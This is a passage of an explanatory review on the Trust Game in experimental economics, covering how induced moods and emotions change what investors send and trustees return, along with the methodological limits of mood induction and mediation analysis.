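# Emotions and the Trust Game: how mood changes what people send and return

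## The Trust Game and how experimenters change mood

The Trust Game, or investment game, is a two-player game that economists and psychologists use to measure trust between strangers. The first player, the investor, decides how much money to send to the second, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies that sum, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much of it to return. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. Since the early 2000s they have also used the game to study emotion. They put players in a good or bad mood, or use a mood players already have, and look for a change in the two amounts.

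### The rules and the selfish prediction

Suppose each player starts with $10 and the investor sends $6, keeping $4. The experimenter triples the $6 to $18, so the trustee now holds $28. If the trustee returns $8, the investor finishes with $12 and the trustee with $20. Both have more than they started with, and their combined total has risen from $20 to $32. If the trustee had returned nothing, the investor would have finished with $4 and the trustee with $28.

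If the investor sends s and the trustee returns r, the investor earns 10 − s + r and the trustee earns 10 + 3s − r. The trustee can return anything from zero to 3s. Some versions give starting money only to the investor, which lowers the trustee's earnings by 10.

To predict what purely selfish players would do, game theorists reason backwards from the last move. The trustee moves last and gains nothing by returning money, so a selfish trustee returns nothing, whatever the investor sent. An investor who foresees this expects to earn 10 − s, which is largest when s is zero, and therefore sends nothing. Each player leaves with $10, although sending everything would have created $40 to divide. The prediction assumes that both players care only about their own money and that the investor knows this about the trustee.

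### The first experiment

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the game to remove the ordinary reasons for trusting someone. The players were University of Minnesota undergraduates in two separate rooms. They played only once, so nobody could build a reputation, and they couldn't sign a contract or punish a partner. The procedure was double blind, so neither the other players nor the experimenters could link a decision to a person.

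Contrary to the selfish prediction, 30 of the 32 investors sent something, and the average was $5.16. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, reports that five investors sent all $10, six sent $5, and the rest were spread across almost every other amount. Trustees returned $4.66 on average, so investors lost an average of 50 cents. But of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. Investors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. By subtraction, the other nineteen senders got back about 65 cents for each dollar they sent.

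In a second treatment, Berg and her co-authors gave 28 new pairs a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done, which they called social history. The average amount sent barely changed, at $5.36, even though the summary showed how many trustees had kept everything. The average amount returned rose to $6.46, and the link between what investors sent and what trustees returned grew stronger. Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour and that people allow for it when they decide whether to trust.

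The link between the amount sent and the amount returned matters more for the study of emotion than either average does. A trustee's return schedule is the amount he or she would return for each amount he or she could receive. It is steep if the trustee returns more to people who sent more, and high and flat if the trustee returns a lot whatever was sent. Cox (2000), in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, fitted a straight line to the 1995 data and found that trustees returned about 69 cents more for each extra dollar sent, a slope only weakly distinguishable from zero, and $1.11 more in the social-history treatment.

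When researchers fit a line across trustees, each person contributes only one point. The strategy method avoids this limitation by asking trustees, before they learn what the investor sent, how much they would return for every possible transfer. The experimenter then carries out the answer that matches the actual transfer. This yields a full schedule of returns for each trustee, including replies to transfers that investors seldom make. However, trustees answer in the abstract, and someone who calmly writes down a reply to a transfer of zero may feel differently when they actually receive nothing. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, tested whether trustees abandon their planned returns when a transfer differs from what they expected.

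### Why neither amount is a pure measure

An investor may send $6 because they expect a good return, because they enjoy a gamble, or because they like the idea of a stranger getting $18 at a cost of $6. In the last case, they would have sent the money even to someone who could not return any. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that investors who saw the game only as an uncertain investment would keep making bad ones, since the average gain from sending is about zero across many experiments. At least some investors must therefore have a motive besides the hope of profit.

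The role of risk in trust has been hard to determine. Houser et al. (2010) discuss earlier work in which neither a simple gamble nor a standard test of risk attitude predicted who would trust. The standard test did not predict choices in the gamble either, so its failure to predict trust was hard to interpret. Houser et al. combined measures of each person's risk attitude with decisions in investment games.

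Several motives can also affect the amount returned. Reciprocity means repaying the investor because the investor was generous. Kindness, or altruism in the economist's sense, means valuing the other player's money regardless of what that player did. A trustee may also dislike inequality, which is easy to mistake for reciprocity. After a transfer of s dollars, the trustee has 10 + 3s and the investor has 10 − s, so the trustee must return 2s to close the gap of 4s. A trustee who cares only about equal shares, and not about the investor's intentions, will therefore return $2 more for each extra dollar sent.

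For the investor, however, dislike of inequality is a reason not to send money, because both players start with the same amount and sending even $1 puts the trustee $4 ahead. Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj conclude in *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior* that any positive transfer shows trust if the investor is selfish or averse to inequality, but not necessarily if the investor might be altruistic.

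### Cox's three games

The economist James Cox proposed separating the motives by adding two dictator games, in which only one player makes a decision.

Game A is the ordinary Trust Game. In game B the investor faces the same choice, with the same tripling, but the trustee cannot return anything. Investors in game B cannot hope to get money back, so whatever they send reflects kindness. The amount sent in game A minus the amount sent in game B is the part due to trust.

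Game C removes the investor's decision. Trustees start with what trustees in game A held after the transfer, and their partners start with what the investors kept. In the worked round above, the trustee would begin with $28 and the partner with $4. The trustee can then give money to the partner. The gap in wealth is the same as in game A, but the partner has done nothing generous, so there is nothing to reciprocate. The amount returned in game A minus the amount given in game C is the part due to reciprocity. Cox did not tell these trustees where their unequal sums came from, so that they would not feel indebted to anyone.

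The subtraction looks like this in Cox's first sample, where players started with $10, and in a later online version by Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, where they started with $1:

| Average, in dollars | Sent, game A | Sent, game B | Due to trust | Returned, game A | Given, game C | Due to reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
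| Cox | 6.00 | 5.81 | 0.19 | 7.17 | 5.10 | 2.07 |
| Mayo and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The two rows differ. In Cox's sample, the 19 cents due to trust could easily be due to chance, while the trustees showed some reciprocity. Online, the trust component was large and clear, but the 9 cents due to reciprocity were statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Cox published the design in 2004, with a different sample, he found both trust and reciprocity. Even in that sample, the giving seen in the dictator games accounted for much of what people sent and returned. EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* reports that 19 of 30 investors sent money in game B and 13 of 32 trustees gave some in game C.

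Later evidence supports trust more strongly than reciprocity. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the 2004 experiment online with participants in the United States. Investors again sent less when trustees could not return anything, but trustees returned about as much whether or not the investor had chosen to send. The reason is unclear. Small stakes might explain it, but Cox and Deck, in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, with 692 participants across 11 treatments, found that reciprocity depended on social distance and not on the level of the payoffs. Mayo and colleagues checked whether online players dropped out more or understood the instructions less well, and neither explained the result. Weak signs of reciprocity reappeared after accounting for how long trustees waited and how quickly they decided. Di Bartolomeo and Papa did find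 reciprocity with the three games, once they accounted for how unequal the players were after the transfer. Together, these results suggest that trustees reciprocate in some settings but would have given much of what they return anyway.

Two limits of the method matter for experiments with mood. First, the subtraction removes kindness but does not separate the other motives. Investors who send more in game A than others send in game B may be confident about the trustee or just comfortable with risk, and the difference between the games doesn't show which. Second, the subtraction compares group averages, so it cannot identify any single player's motives. Cox and colleagues would have preferred to have the same people play every game, but they had concluded from earlier data that giving people more than one decision changes what they do, so they assigned different people to each game.

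### Moods, emotions and where they come from

Psychologists usually use "emotion" for a fairly brief feeling about something specific, such as anger at a driver, and "mood" for a milder, longer-lasting state that isn't about anything specific. The experiments do not always separate the two, since a film clip may produce both.

Valence is whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. A simple hypothesis based on valence is that people trust more when they feel good and less when they feel bad. *Trust and Emotion* (2021), a review chapter, reports a roughly similar overall pattern, in which happiness can raise trust and anxiety can lower it. But anger, fear, sadness and guilt are all unpleasant, and they differ in their appraisals, the judgements that go with an emotion, such as who caused the event or how certain the situation is. Anger typically involves blaming another person and feeling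 sure about it, fear involves uncertainty about what comes next, and guilt involves blaming oneself. The sender in a Trust Game depends on another person's conduct and faces an uncertain return, so two equally unpleasant feelings could push the amount sent in different directions.

Emotions also differ in their source. An integral emotion comes from the decision, the partner or the outcome, like an investor's anger at a trustee who kept everything. An incidental emotion comes from something unrelated. *The Effect of Emotional States on Decision Making* (Çıbık, 2017) gives the example of people who judged political slogans more favourably just after enjoying a free lunch. Incidental emotions should be irrelevant to a player who thinks clearly about the game, and they are practical for experimenters, who can assign them at random. Cause and effect are harder to separate with integral emotions,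 because an angry investor has usually also learned something about trustees, and either the anger or the lesson might explain a smaller transfer in the next round.

### Producing a mood and checking it

A mood induction is any procedure for putting participants into a chosen emotional state. Film clips are the most common method in this literature. Çıbık, at Sabancı University in Turkey, showed students about nine minutes of film before a set of games that included Cox's three. The happy group watched comic scenes from *When Harry Met Sally* and *There's Something About Mary*, and the sad group watched deaths and their aftermath in *Dead Man Walking*, *Life Is Beautiful* and *Schindler's List*. A neutral group watched clips such as one of a man clearing out his desk drawers. The clips came from a published collection of clips that earlier viewers had rated for the feelings they aroused.

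Other experimenters ask participants to recall and describe a time when they felt very angry or very grateful, for example. This can target one emotion more precisely than a film can, because participants choose an event they appraised in the way that produces that emotion. But someone who has spent five minutes writing about a betrayal has also been thinking about untrustworthy people, and may send less because of those thoughts rather than the anger.

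Experimenters can make participants anxious by threatening them with electric shocks. They attach electrodes and warn that shocks may come at unpredictable moments during some decisions but not others. The anxiety lasts as long as the threat does, whereas the effect of a film fades. The same person can also make decisions both with and without the threat.

Natural events such as football matches and changes in the weather produce stronger and more ordinary feelings than a laboratory can. They seem to affect even quite serious decisions. Çıbık cites a study in which a country's stock returns were 0.21 per cent lower after its team lost an international match. But researchers have less control over natural events than over a laboratory experiment. They can't randomly assign people to support the losing side, and a defeat may change more than mood.

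Whatever the method, the researcher needs evidence that it worked, which psychologists call a manipulation check. Usually participants rate their feelings on a scale. In a shock experiment one can also measure a bodily sign of arousal such as sweating. Çıbık's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show both what a check can establish and what it can turn up by accident:

| Average rating | Neutral films | Happy films | Sad films |
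|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 2.01 | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Sad | 1.71 | 1.35 | 5.41 |
| Angry | 1.26 | 1.47 | 4.76 |
| Disgusted | 1.27 | 2.32 | 4.54 |
| Strength of feeling overall | 2.60 | 4.07 | 5.63 |

The films made the happy group happier and the sad group sadder than the neutral group. But the sad films also made people almost as angry and disgusted as sad, as might be expected from a scene of bodies in a concentration camp, and they aroused much stronger feelings than the comedies did. If the sad group then plays differently, sadness is only one of the possible reasons, and comparing the sad and happy groups partly means comparing strong feelings with moderate ones.

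The timing of mood ratings is also a problem. Çıbık's students rated the films after finishing all the games, so they were recalling how they had felt while watching, and their ratings cannot show how much of that feeling remained when they made their decisions. Asking before the game would settle that, but it would also draw attention to the mood. People who notice that a film has upset them may guess the study's purpose or correct for the feeling.

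### Three routes from mood to money

Suppose that an induction works and the amount sent changes. Mood could have acted on the investor's tastes, on beliefs about the partner, or on the attitude to risk. A rough calculation keeps them apart. Let a be the value that the investor places on a dollar in the trustee's pocket, compared with a dollar of their own. Let b be the number of dollars that the investor expects back for each dollar sent, and let k be what the investor would pay, per dollar sent, to avoid the uncertainty. Sending a dollar is then worthwhile if

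b − 1 + a(3 − b) − k > 0.

The first part, b − 1, is the expected profit. The second is the investor's pleasure in the trustee's gain, since the trustee receives three dollars and returns b of them. In the first treatment of the 1995 experiment, trustees returned about 90 cents per dollar sent. With b at 0.9, a selfish investor who does not mind risk (a and k both zero) expects to lose ten cents on the dollar and sends nothing. The same investor would send money if he valued each dollar the trustee gains at five cents, or if b rose to just over 1. A selfish investor who expects b to be 1.2 will still keep the money if k is above 0.2. The formula implies that investors send either everything or nothing, which real investors do not do, but it shows why we cannot tell from the amount sent alone what caused it to change. A cheerful investor may send more because he is kinder, more optimistic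 or bolder.

Separating the routes takes extra measurements. In game B nothing can come back and nothing is uncertain, so if a mood changes the amount sent, it has changed tastes. To measure beliefs, the experimenter can ask investors how much they expect to get back. These expectations are central to what many researchers mean by trust. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, for example, starts from a definition in which a person accepts vulnerability because he or she expects reciprocity. To test the risk route, the experimenter can have investors choose among lotteries with no partner involved. Lottery choices have predicted trust poorly, though, so a null result is weak evidence against this route.

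The trustee's decision is simpler to interpret. Trustees move last and know what they will earn from each choice, so their decision doesn't depend on their attitude to risk or a forecast of what the partner will do. The one belief that may still matter is whether the investor sent money out of generosity or in the hope of profit. Otherwise, a mood that changes the amount returned must do so by changing the trustee's tastes: how much they care about the investor's money, equal shares, or repaying a favour.

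## Anger, gratitude, anxiety and disgust: from rated trust to money sent

Later studies of emotion in the Trust Game often build on experiments that did not use the game. In *Feeling and Believing* (2005), Dunn and Schweitzer induced incidental emotions and asked participants to rate how much they trusted a particular person, with no money at stake. The measure of trust was the average answer to ten questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions included how likely the person was to repay a $40 loan and how likely the participant was to give the person an important letter to post.

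In the formula for the investor's decision, these answers mostly reflect b, the return an investor expects. They reveal little about how much an investor values the partner's money or dislikes uncertainty. An emotion could therefore lower rated trust but leave the amount sent unchanged, or even increase that amount.

### Five experiments on rated trust

In their first experiment, Dunn and Schweitzer recruited 120 people at a large railway station in the north-eastern United States, in exchange for a candy bar. Participants listed three to five things that made them most angry, sad or happy, then described the most intense such episode of their lives in enough detail to make a reader feel the same way. They wrote about births, deaths and destructive neighbours. In what looked like a separate survey, they then rated how much they trusted a coworker or acquaintance. Happy writers were the most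 trusting, followed by sad writers and then angry ones. Half the participants named the person before writing and half afterwards. The order made no difference, so angry writers had not just chosen a less reliable person.

The happy and angry groups differed by 1.73 points, or about two standard deviations. Effects that large are rare in psychology, and it is surprising that a short essay on an unrelated topic produced one. The gaps in the later experiments were smaller, though most were still large.

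The second experiment, with 64 people from the same station, tested whether the memories alone could have changed the ratings. Half of the participants wrote about anger or gratitude as before. The other half only thought of a time when they had felt very angry at or grateful to someone, and reported whether it had come to mind immediately. The anger and gratitude groups gave different ratings after writing but not after the brief recall. Dunn and Schweitzer took this as evidence that the feeling, rather than the memory alone, changed the ratings. The evidence is only partial, because the people who wrote also spent much longer thinking about how somebody had treated them.

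The table gives the average ratings from the other four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Person rated | Average trust, by induced emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 people at a station | Coworker or acquaintance | Happy 5.78, sad 5.06, angry 4.05 |
| 3 | 161 people at a station | Coworker or acquaintance | Grateful 5.74, proud 5.12, guilty 5.07, angry 4.47 |
| 4, no message about the films | 107 students in all | Student in a filmed interview | Happy 5.44, angry 4.87 |
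| 4, message about the films | As above | As above | Happy 5.39, angry 5.33 |
| 5 | 175 students in all | Fellow student they did not know well | Grateful 5.77, neutral 5.06, angry 4.45 |

Only the fifth experiment had a neutral group, whose members described the last classroom they had been in. It is therefore the only one showing that anger lowered trust and gratitude raised it relative to an ordinary state. The other experiments show only that the emotional groups differed from one another.

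### Why anger and guilt might differ

In the third experiment, the proud and guilty groups gave almost the same trust ratings. If only valence mattered, guilt would lower trust as much as anger does, and pride would raise it as much as gratitude does.

To explain this, Dunn and Schweitzer drew on an older theory that people often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it, and can mistake a feeling they already have for their reaction to it. The psychologists Schwarz and Clore had found that people reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers first prompted people to attribute their mood to the weather.

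Dunn and Schweitzer added that a feeling carries over more easily when its appraisal, the sense of who or what caused it, fits the judgement. Trust is a judgement about another person, and anger and gratitude usually concern something another person did. A manager who is angry with a client may therefore mistake that anger for feelings about a subordinate. Guilt and pride concern one's own conduct, so a manager's guilt seems to have no bearing on the subordinate. Sadness often concerns something nobody controlled, such as an illness. Happiness has no typical cause of this kind, so it can affect many sorts of judgement.

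To test this, they asked participants in the third experiment how much someone else had controlled the event they described. On a 7-point scale, the answers averaged 5.2 for both anger and gratitude, 3.8 for pride and 3.6 for guilt. These answers statistically accounted for the difference in trust between grateful and proud people, and between angry and guilty people. This evidence supports the account, but participants answered the questions about control only after they had rated their trust, so their view of the acquaintance might have coloured their view of the earlier event.

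The fourth and fifth experiments tested two limits that the theory implies. In the fourth, students watched an interview in which a 20-year-old man answered 32 bland questions, such as how often he went to the grocery store. They then watched either a Robin Williams comedy routine or a scene from the film *Witness* in which teenagers harass an Amish man, followed by a short text about real attacks on Amish people. Before rating the man from the interview, half of the students saw a ten-second message saying that even short film clips like these can influence people's emotions. Angry students who saw the message trusted the man about as much as happy students did. The message removed the effect of anger on trust, even though these students were still about as angry as those who had not seen it.

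In the fifth experiment, anger and gratitude had no detectable effect on ratings of a fellow student the participant knew well. Dunn and Schweitzer suggest that people simply recall the opinion they already have of a close friend. Ratings of friends were near the top of the scale, which could have hidden a difference, but the answers of angry and grateful participants had nearly identical distributions.

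Investors in a Trust Game have no settled opinion of their partner. If the account is right and also applies to money, angry investors should send less and guilty ones should send about the usual amount.

### One memory, several feelings

Testing that prediction requires making people angry without causing much other emotion, which is difficult. *Did that scare you?* (2016), from an issue of *Political Analysis* partly devoted to this problem, contrasts inducing emotions with showing campaign advertisements. Researchers can be fairly confident that they have shown someone an advertisement, but they have no "political anxiety pill" to give one group while another gets a placebo.

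The same problem appears in the manipulation check for Dunn and Schweitzer's third experiment, in which 42 people rated their feelings from 0 to 8. Those who had written about gratitude rated themselves 6.40 for gratitude, but also 3.85 for pride and 3.15 for guilt. They felt guiltier than those who had written about anger, perhaps because people who remember a great kindness may also remember not repaying it. The intended feeling was clearly the strongest in every group, but the writing task, like Çıbık's sad films, did not isolate it.

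In *The Influence of Emotion on Trust*, Myers and Tingley (2016) addressed this problem with an experiment that used the Trust Game itself. The writing task matters for their field as well as for trust research. Their online appendix lists the studies of emotion published over eight years in five journals of political science and political communication. Thirteen were experiments that induced a specific emotion, and seven of those did so by asking people to recall and describe an event.

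### Anxiety, anger and guilt with money at stake

Myers and Tingley gave the investor $5 and the trustee nothing, and otherwise kept the usual rules. They induced anxiety, anger or guilt in separate groups and included a control group. Participants rated how much they felt each of 40 feelings at that moment on a 5-point scale. They had answered three standard survey questions about trust in other people when they signed up, on average more than a day earlier. Each induction raised its intended emotion more than the other inductions did.

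Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a treatment into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Here the treatment is the anxiety induction and the intermediate variable, or mediator, is the anxiety that people reported. In its simplest form the analysis fits two lines, where T is 1 for people in the anxiety group and 0 for people in the control group:

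anxiety = constant + βT + error

amount sent = constant + γT + λ × anxiety + error

The induction raises anxiety by β points, and each point of anxiety changes the amount sent by λ dollars, so the mediated effect is βλ. The direct effect, γ, is the part of the induction's effect on the amount sent that doesn't go through anxiety. The total effect, βλ + γ, is the unadjusted difference between the groups in the average amount sent.

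Suppose, using invented numbers, that the induction raises anxiety by one point and that, within each group, people who are one point more anxious send 40 cents less. The mediated effect is then minus 40 cents. If the anxiety group sends 20 cents more than the control group on average, the direct effect must be plus 60 cents.

The signs in this example match what Myers and Tingley found. In a simple comparison of the groups, anxiety would have appeared to increase the amount sent, but the part of the effect that ran through reported anxiety was negative. Anger and guilt had no detectable effect on sending. Myers and Tingley concluded that unpleasant emotions reduce trust only if they also make people less certain about their situation. Anxiety does this, whereas anger and guilt both involve high certainty. Anger and guilt differ in whom the person blames, so on Dunn and Schweitzer's account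 anger should have reduced sending and guilt should not have.

The conclusion depends on an assumption called sequential ignorability. The first part is that the researchers assigned people to groups at random, which the design ensures. The second is that among people in the same group with the same measured characteristics, differences in anxiety are as good as random. Nobody assigned these differences, and no test can confirm that they were random. A generally wary person, for example, might become more anxious during the task and also send less money, even if the anxiety itself had no effect. Myers and Tingley adjusted for this using three earlier survey questions about trust, which are unlikely to capture everything relevant.

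A second kind of violation occurs when the induction produces another feeling that affects both the anxiety and the decision. The usual form of the analysis allows for other feelings, but not for ones that have both effects. If remembering a frightening event makes someone sad, and the sadness makes them both more anxious and less generous, the method wrongly counts some of the effect of sadness as an effect of anxiety. This violation is more awkward than the first because Myers and Tingley adopted the method to deal with inductions that produce unintended feelings, and it handles only some of these cases.

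They also calculated how badly the assumption would have to fail to overturn the result. An unmeasured characteristic would have to explain about 20 per cent of the remaining variation both in anxiety and in the amount sent before the mediated effect turned positive. That is a lot for a single trait, although several smaller ones might add up to it. The result also held in a model that accounts for the limits of $0 and $5 on what investors could send. The mediated effect was strongest among investors who sent relatively little.

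In another check, Myers and Tingley replaced reported anxiety with a general measure of negative feeling. Negative feeling reduced the amount sent in the anxiety group but not in the anger or guilt group. This agrees with their account, but here they assumed that the anxiety induction had made people less certain. The evidence for the role of certainty therefore comes mainly from comparing anxiety with anger and guilt, which differ from it in other ways too.

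The experiment gives stronger evidence against a simple effect of anger on sending than for a negative effect of anxiety. Random assignment by itself supports the comparison between groups, and for anxiety that comparison pointed toward more sending. Anxiety may well reduce sending, but showing this would take other evidence, such as experiments that keep players under threat of an electric shock while they decide.

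### Anger and the amounts that women and men send

*Angry Women Are More Trusting* (2021), a study of German university students, used the game to test anger alone. The researchers expected anger to increase trust. They reasoned that angry people feel certain and in control and tend to pursue rewards, which should make them less averse to risk. Earlier experiments by Lerner and Keltner had found that angry people judge risks more optimistically than fearful people. The researchers also expected a stronger effect in women, because earlier work suggested that women's decisions to trust depend more on social cues than men's.

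The 210 participants wrote about either the time another person had made them angriest or the mundane events of the previous day. Both players in each pair started with 30 points, worth €3, and the investor could send 0, 10, 20 or 30 points. Every participant made the investor's decision first and learned only afterwards that they would also play the trustee.

Angry women sent 4.62 points more than women in the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Angry men sent 2.37 points less than other men, which could easily be chance. In the control group, men sent about 6.5 points more than women, but this gap disappeared among angry participants. Across both sexes, anger raised the amount sent by only about one point out of 30, well within the range of chance. Myers and Tingley also did not find an effect of anger, but an average near zero can hide a difference between groups.

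The researchers explained the result by social distance, meaning how close participants felt to their partner. Participants chose one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, scored from 1 (close) to 7 (distant). Angry women felt somewhat closer to their partner than other women did (5.02 against 5.64), while angry men felt more distant than other men (5.19 against 4.51). People who felt closer sent more. But participants rated the distance after playing, so sending a lot might have made women feel closer.

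A second study, with 106 students, changed social distance directly. Some participants chatted online for five minutes, in anonymous groups of four, before they learned that they would play a game with someone from the group. Women who had chatted sent 7.43 points more than women who had not, while men sent about the same either way. This is good evidence that a little contact makes women send more. But the study did not induce anger, so it does not show that anger works by making women feel closer to strangers. The two studies are also less consistent with each other than the researchers suggest. Their model of the first study estimates one effect of distance on sending for both sexes, but they explain the second study's results by suggesting that men's trust may not depend on distance.

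The finding conflicts with Dunn and Schweitzer's, and the researchers offered two reasons. The first, that Dunn and Schweitzer had neither asked for anger at another person nor checked whether people blamed someone else, is mistaken for at least the third experiment. In that experiment, Dunn and Schweitzer asked for occasions of anger at another person, and the participants' answers about control confirmed that they had recalled such occasions. The second, that ratings and money measure different things, is more persuasive. Anger could make an investor expect a smaller return from the partner (a lower b) and also mind the uncertainty less (a lower k). Ratings would reflect only the first change. The amount sent would reflect both, and could fall, rise or stay the same depending on which was larger. This remains a conjecture because none of these experiments measured both changes in the same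 angry people.

### Disgust, sadness and regret

For disgust, the results for ratings and money do agree. *On Trust and Disgust* (Kugler, Ye and colleagues, 2020) used virtual reality to make some participants disgusted and others sad. Disgusted participants judged other people as less trustworthy, and sent less in a Trust Game than the sad and control groups did. The effect disappeared when participants were aware of the source of their feelings, as it had for anger in Dunn and Schweitzer's fourth experiment, which measured ratings rather than money.

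Herreros (2025) reports in the sociology conference paper *Distrusting Disgust* that induced disgust reduced trust in the game compared with a neutral condition, while sadness had no effect. People who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring how easily they feel disgust also sent less. This questionnaire result is a correlation, and easily disgusted people may differ from others in many ways, but induced disgust also reduced trust. The conference abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it is unclear how much disgust mattered.

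Herreros also introduced a sanction against opportunistic behaviour, and the effect of disgust disappeared. He concludes that disgusted people still respond rationally to incentives, and that institutions can support trust. The result also suggests that disgust works mainly by lowering b, the return an investor expects. A sanction should raise b because it gives the trustee a reason to return money. It would have been less likely to cancel the effect if disgust had mainly made investors care less about the partner's welfare. The judgements of trustworthiness that Kugler and colleagues collected also support this explanation.

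The result for sadness fits Dunn and Schweitzer's account, since nobody is to blame for most sad events. It also undermines the idea that any unpleasant feeling reduces trust. Disgust is harder to explain. Someone disgusted by rotting food is not blaming another person and usually has little doubt about what is wrong, so if the induced disgust was of this kind, neither blame nor uncertainty explains why investors sent less. Kugler and colleagues point instead to a known association between disgust and harsher moral judgements. On that view, disgust matters because it involves a readiness to condemn people, which neither account includes.

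Martinez and Zeelenberg's *Trust me (or not)* reports three experiments in which regret reduced both the amount sent and the amount returned, while disappointment increased both. People typically feel regret about their own choices, so on Dunn and Schweitzer's account it should have had little effect on trust in someone else. The changes in the amount returned are also hard to explain by certainty, because trustees face no uncertain outcome. Regret and disappointment most likely changed the trustees' tastes instead.

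Kugler and colleagues also found that asking players about their feelings can make these explanations harder to test. In one study, face-reading software recorded players' expressions during a repeated game, and players who showed more disgust trusted less. When the researchers repeated the study and also asked players to report their feelings, the questions disturbed their emotions, and the correlations between emotions and trust disappeared. This is a particular problem for mediation analysis, which needs a measure of each person's feelings.

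### Whether reported feelings explain the effects

The argument so far depends on the assumption that if an induction changes both a feeling and a decision, the feeling probably caused the change in the decision. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024) tested this assumption in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, using lotteries, which involve no partner to trust. Their results are relevant to the Trust Game because they concern k, the price an investor would pay to avoid uncertainty.

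Masters and colleagues showed 186 students at the University of Nottingham one of three films. The control group watched a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef. A second group watched a scene from *The Shining* in which a boy looks for his mother in an empty corridor, a clip known to produce fear and little else. The third group watched news reports about the BSE crisis of the 1990s, when scientists linked infected beef to a fatal brain disease. The researchers chose these reports because real events usually arouse several emotions at once.

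The students then decided how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of a chance to win £12. They knew that the chance was 50 per cent in one lottery but did not know it in the other, a condition economists call ambiguity. The second lottery is closer to the investor's position, because investors do not know the odds that a stranger will return anything. The table shows how the students' average valuation of each lottery differed from the control group's.

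| | Fear film | News reports |
|---|---|---|
| Men, known odds | −£0.49 | −£0.91 |
| Men, unknown odds | −£0.76 | −£1.18 |
| Women, known odds | +£0.04 | −£0.10 |
| Women, unknown odds | −£0.30 | −£0.11 |

The films made men more cautious, and the effect was larger for the news reports and for unknown odds. All but the smallest of the differences for men were statistically significant, and none of the differences for women were. In the German study of anger, by contrast, only women responded. The two studies used different emotions and different decisions, so both could be right, but the reversal is a reason to wait for replications before building a theory on either.

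Masters and colleagues suggest that women may be better on average at identifying where their feelings come from, and so less likely to let them affect other decisions. This fits the evidence that awareness removes the effect. But if it were true, anger should also affect women less than men in the Trust Game, and it affected them more.

The students rated 25 emotions on a scale from 0 to 8, before the film and again after the lotteries. As intended, the fear film raised fear by about 2.2 points and left the other unpleasant feelings almost unchanged. Men who lost more of their calm, pleasant feelings valued the lotteries less, but men whose fear rose most did not. The loss of calm, pleasant feelings could account for almost all of the film's effect on men when the odds were known, and for 58 per cent of it when they were unknown. The link was considerably weaker when the researchers used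 only the second ratings instead of the change between the two.

The news reports had the larger effect, but none of the feelings the researchers measured explained it. Although the reports raised disgust, fear and general unpleasantness, changes in these feelings did not predict how the men valued the lotteries.

These null results are weaker evidence than the effects of the films themselves. Each analysis of men relied on only a few dozen people per group, and self-reports are imprecise, which makes real relationships look smaller. Masters and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory. Even so, the null results weaken the case that an induced emotion causes the effect attributed to it. A researcher who had measured only fear and compared only group averages would have concluded that fear made the men cautious.

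A film about infected beef may make people cautious by reminding them that ordinary things can carry hidden dangers, regardless of how it makes them feel. The writing tasks used with the Trust Game may also affect people through the thoughts they prompt rather than the feelings. Of the experiments described here, only Dunn and Schweitzer's second tried to separate the two, and it measured ratings of trust, not money sent.

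## Sending money under threat of electric shock

Engelmann, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *The neural circuitry of affect-induced distortions of trust*, used the threat of electric shock to test whether an unpleasant state unrelated to the game changes how much investors send. This method does not require people to relive a betrayal or watch a distressing film, so the thoughts that such tasks prompt are less of a concern. The same investors also put money into a lottery with no partner, so the researchers could see whether any change was specific to trust.

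The participants were 41 volunteers from universities in Zürich, with an average age of 22. They made their decisions in a brain scanner. In each round they had 24 Swiss francs and chose how much to send from five options, which always included zero and the full 24 francs.

### The same person with and without the threat

Before the game, the researchers attached two electrodes to the back of each participant's left hand. They adjusted the current until the participant rated the weak pulse 1 or 2 and the strong pulse 8 or 9 on a scale where 10 meant the most pain they could tolerate.

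Participants made three decisions in each block of about 39 seconds. At the start of a block, the word "strong" or "weak" appeared on the screen, followed by one pulse of that strength as a reminder. The background colour then indicated the strength for the rest of the block. Further pulses came at random moments, on average one per block, so participants made their decisions knowing that a pulse could come at any time. It would be painful in a strong block and barely noticeable in a weak one.

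Because the threat ended with the block, each participant could make 21 decisions in each of four conditions: sending or investing, with or without the threat. Testing the same people in every condition matters because people differ so much in how much they send. The participants' individual averages had a standard deviation of about 5 francs, so two separate groups of 20 could easily have differed by a franc by chance. But people who sent a lot without the threat also sent a lot with it. Engelmann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the two amounts, so comparing each person's decisions with and without the threat removes most of the variation between people.

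### A lottery built from trustees' decisions

The researchers needed a second decision with the same money and odds but no partner, so that they could distinguish a loss of trust from a general reluctance to take risks.

The researchers first collected return schedules from real trustees, using the strategy method. In the trust rounds, they matched each investor at random with one of these trustees, who later received the money that the decision produced. In the lottery rounds, a computer drew the return at random from the same trustees' decisions. This kept the payouts comparable, so that a difference in how the threat affected the two decisions would not simply reflect the money at stake. Participants did not learn their returns between rounds, so experience could not make them more or less trusting. At the end, the researchers paid them for two rounds chosen by dice.

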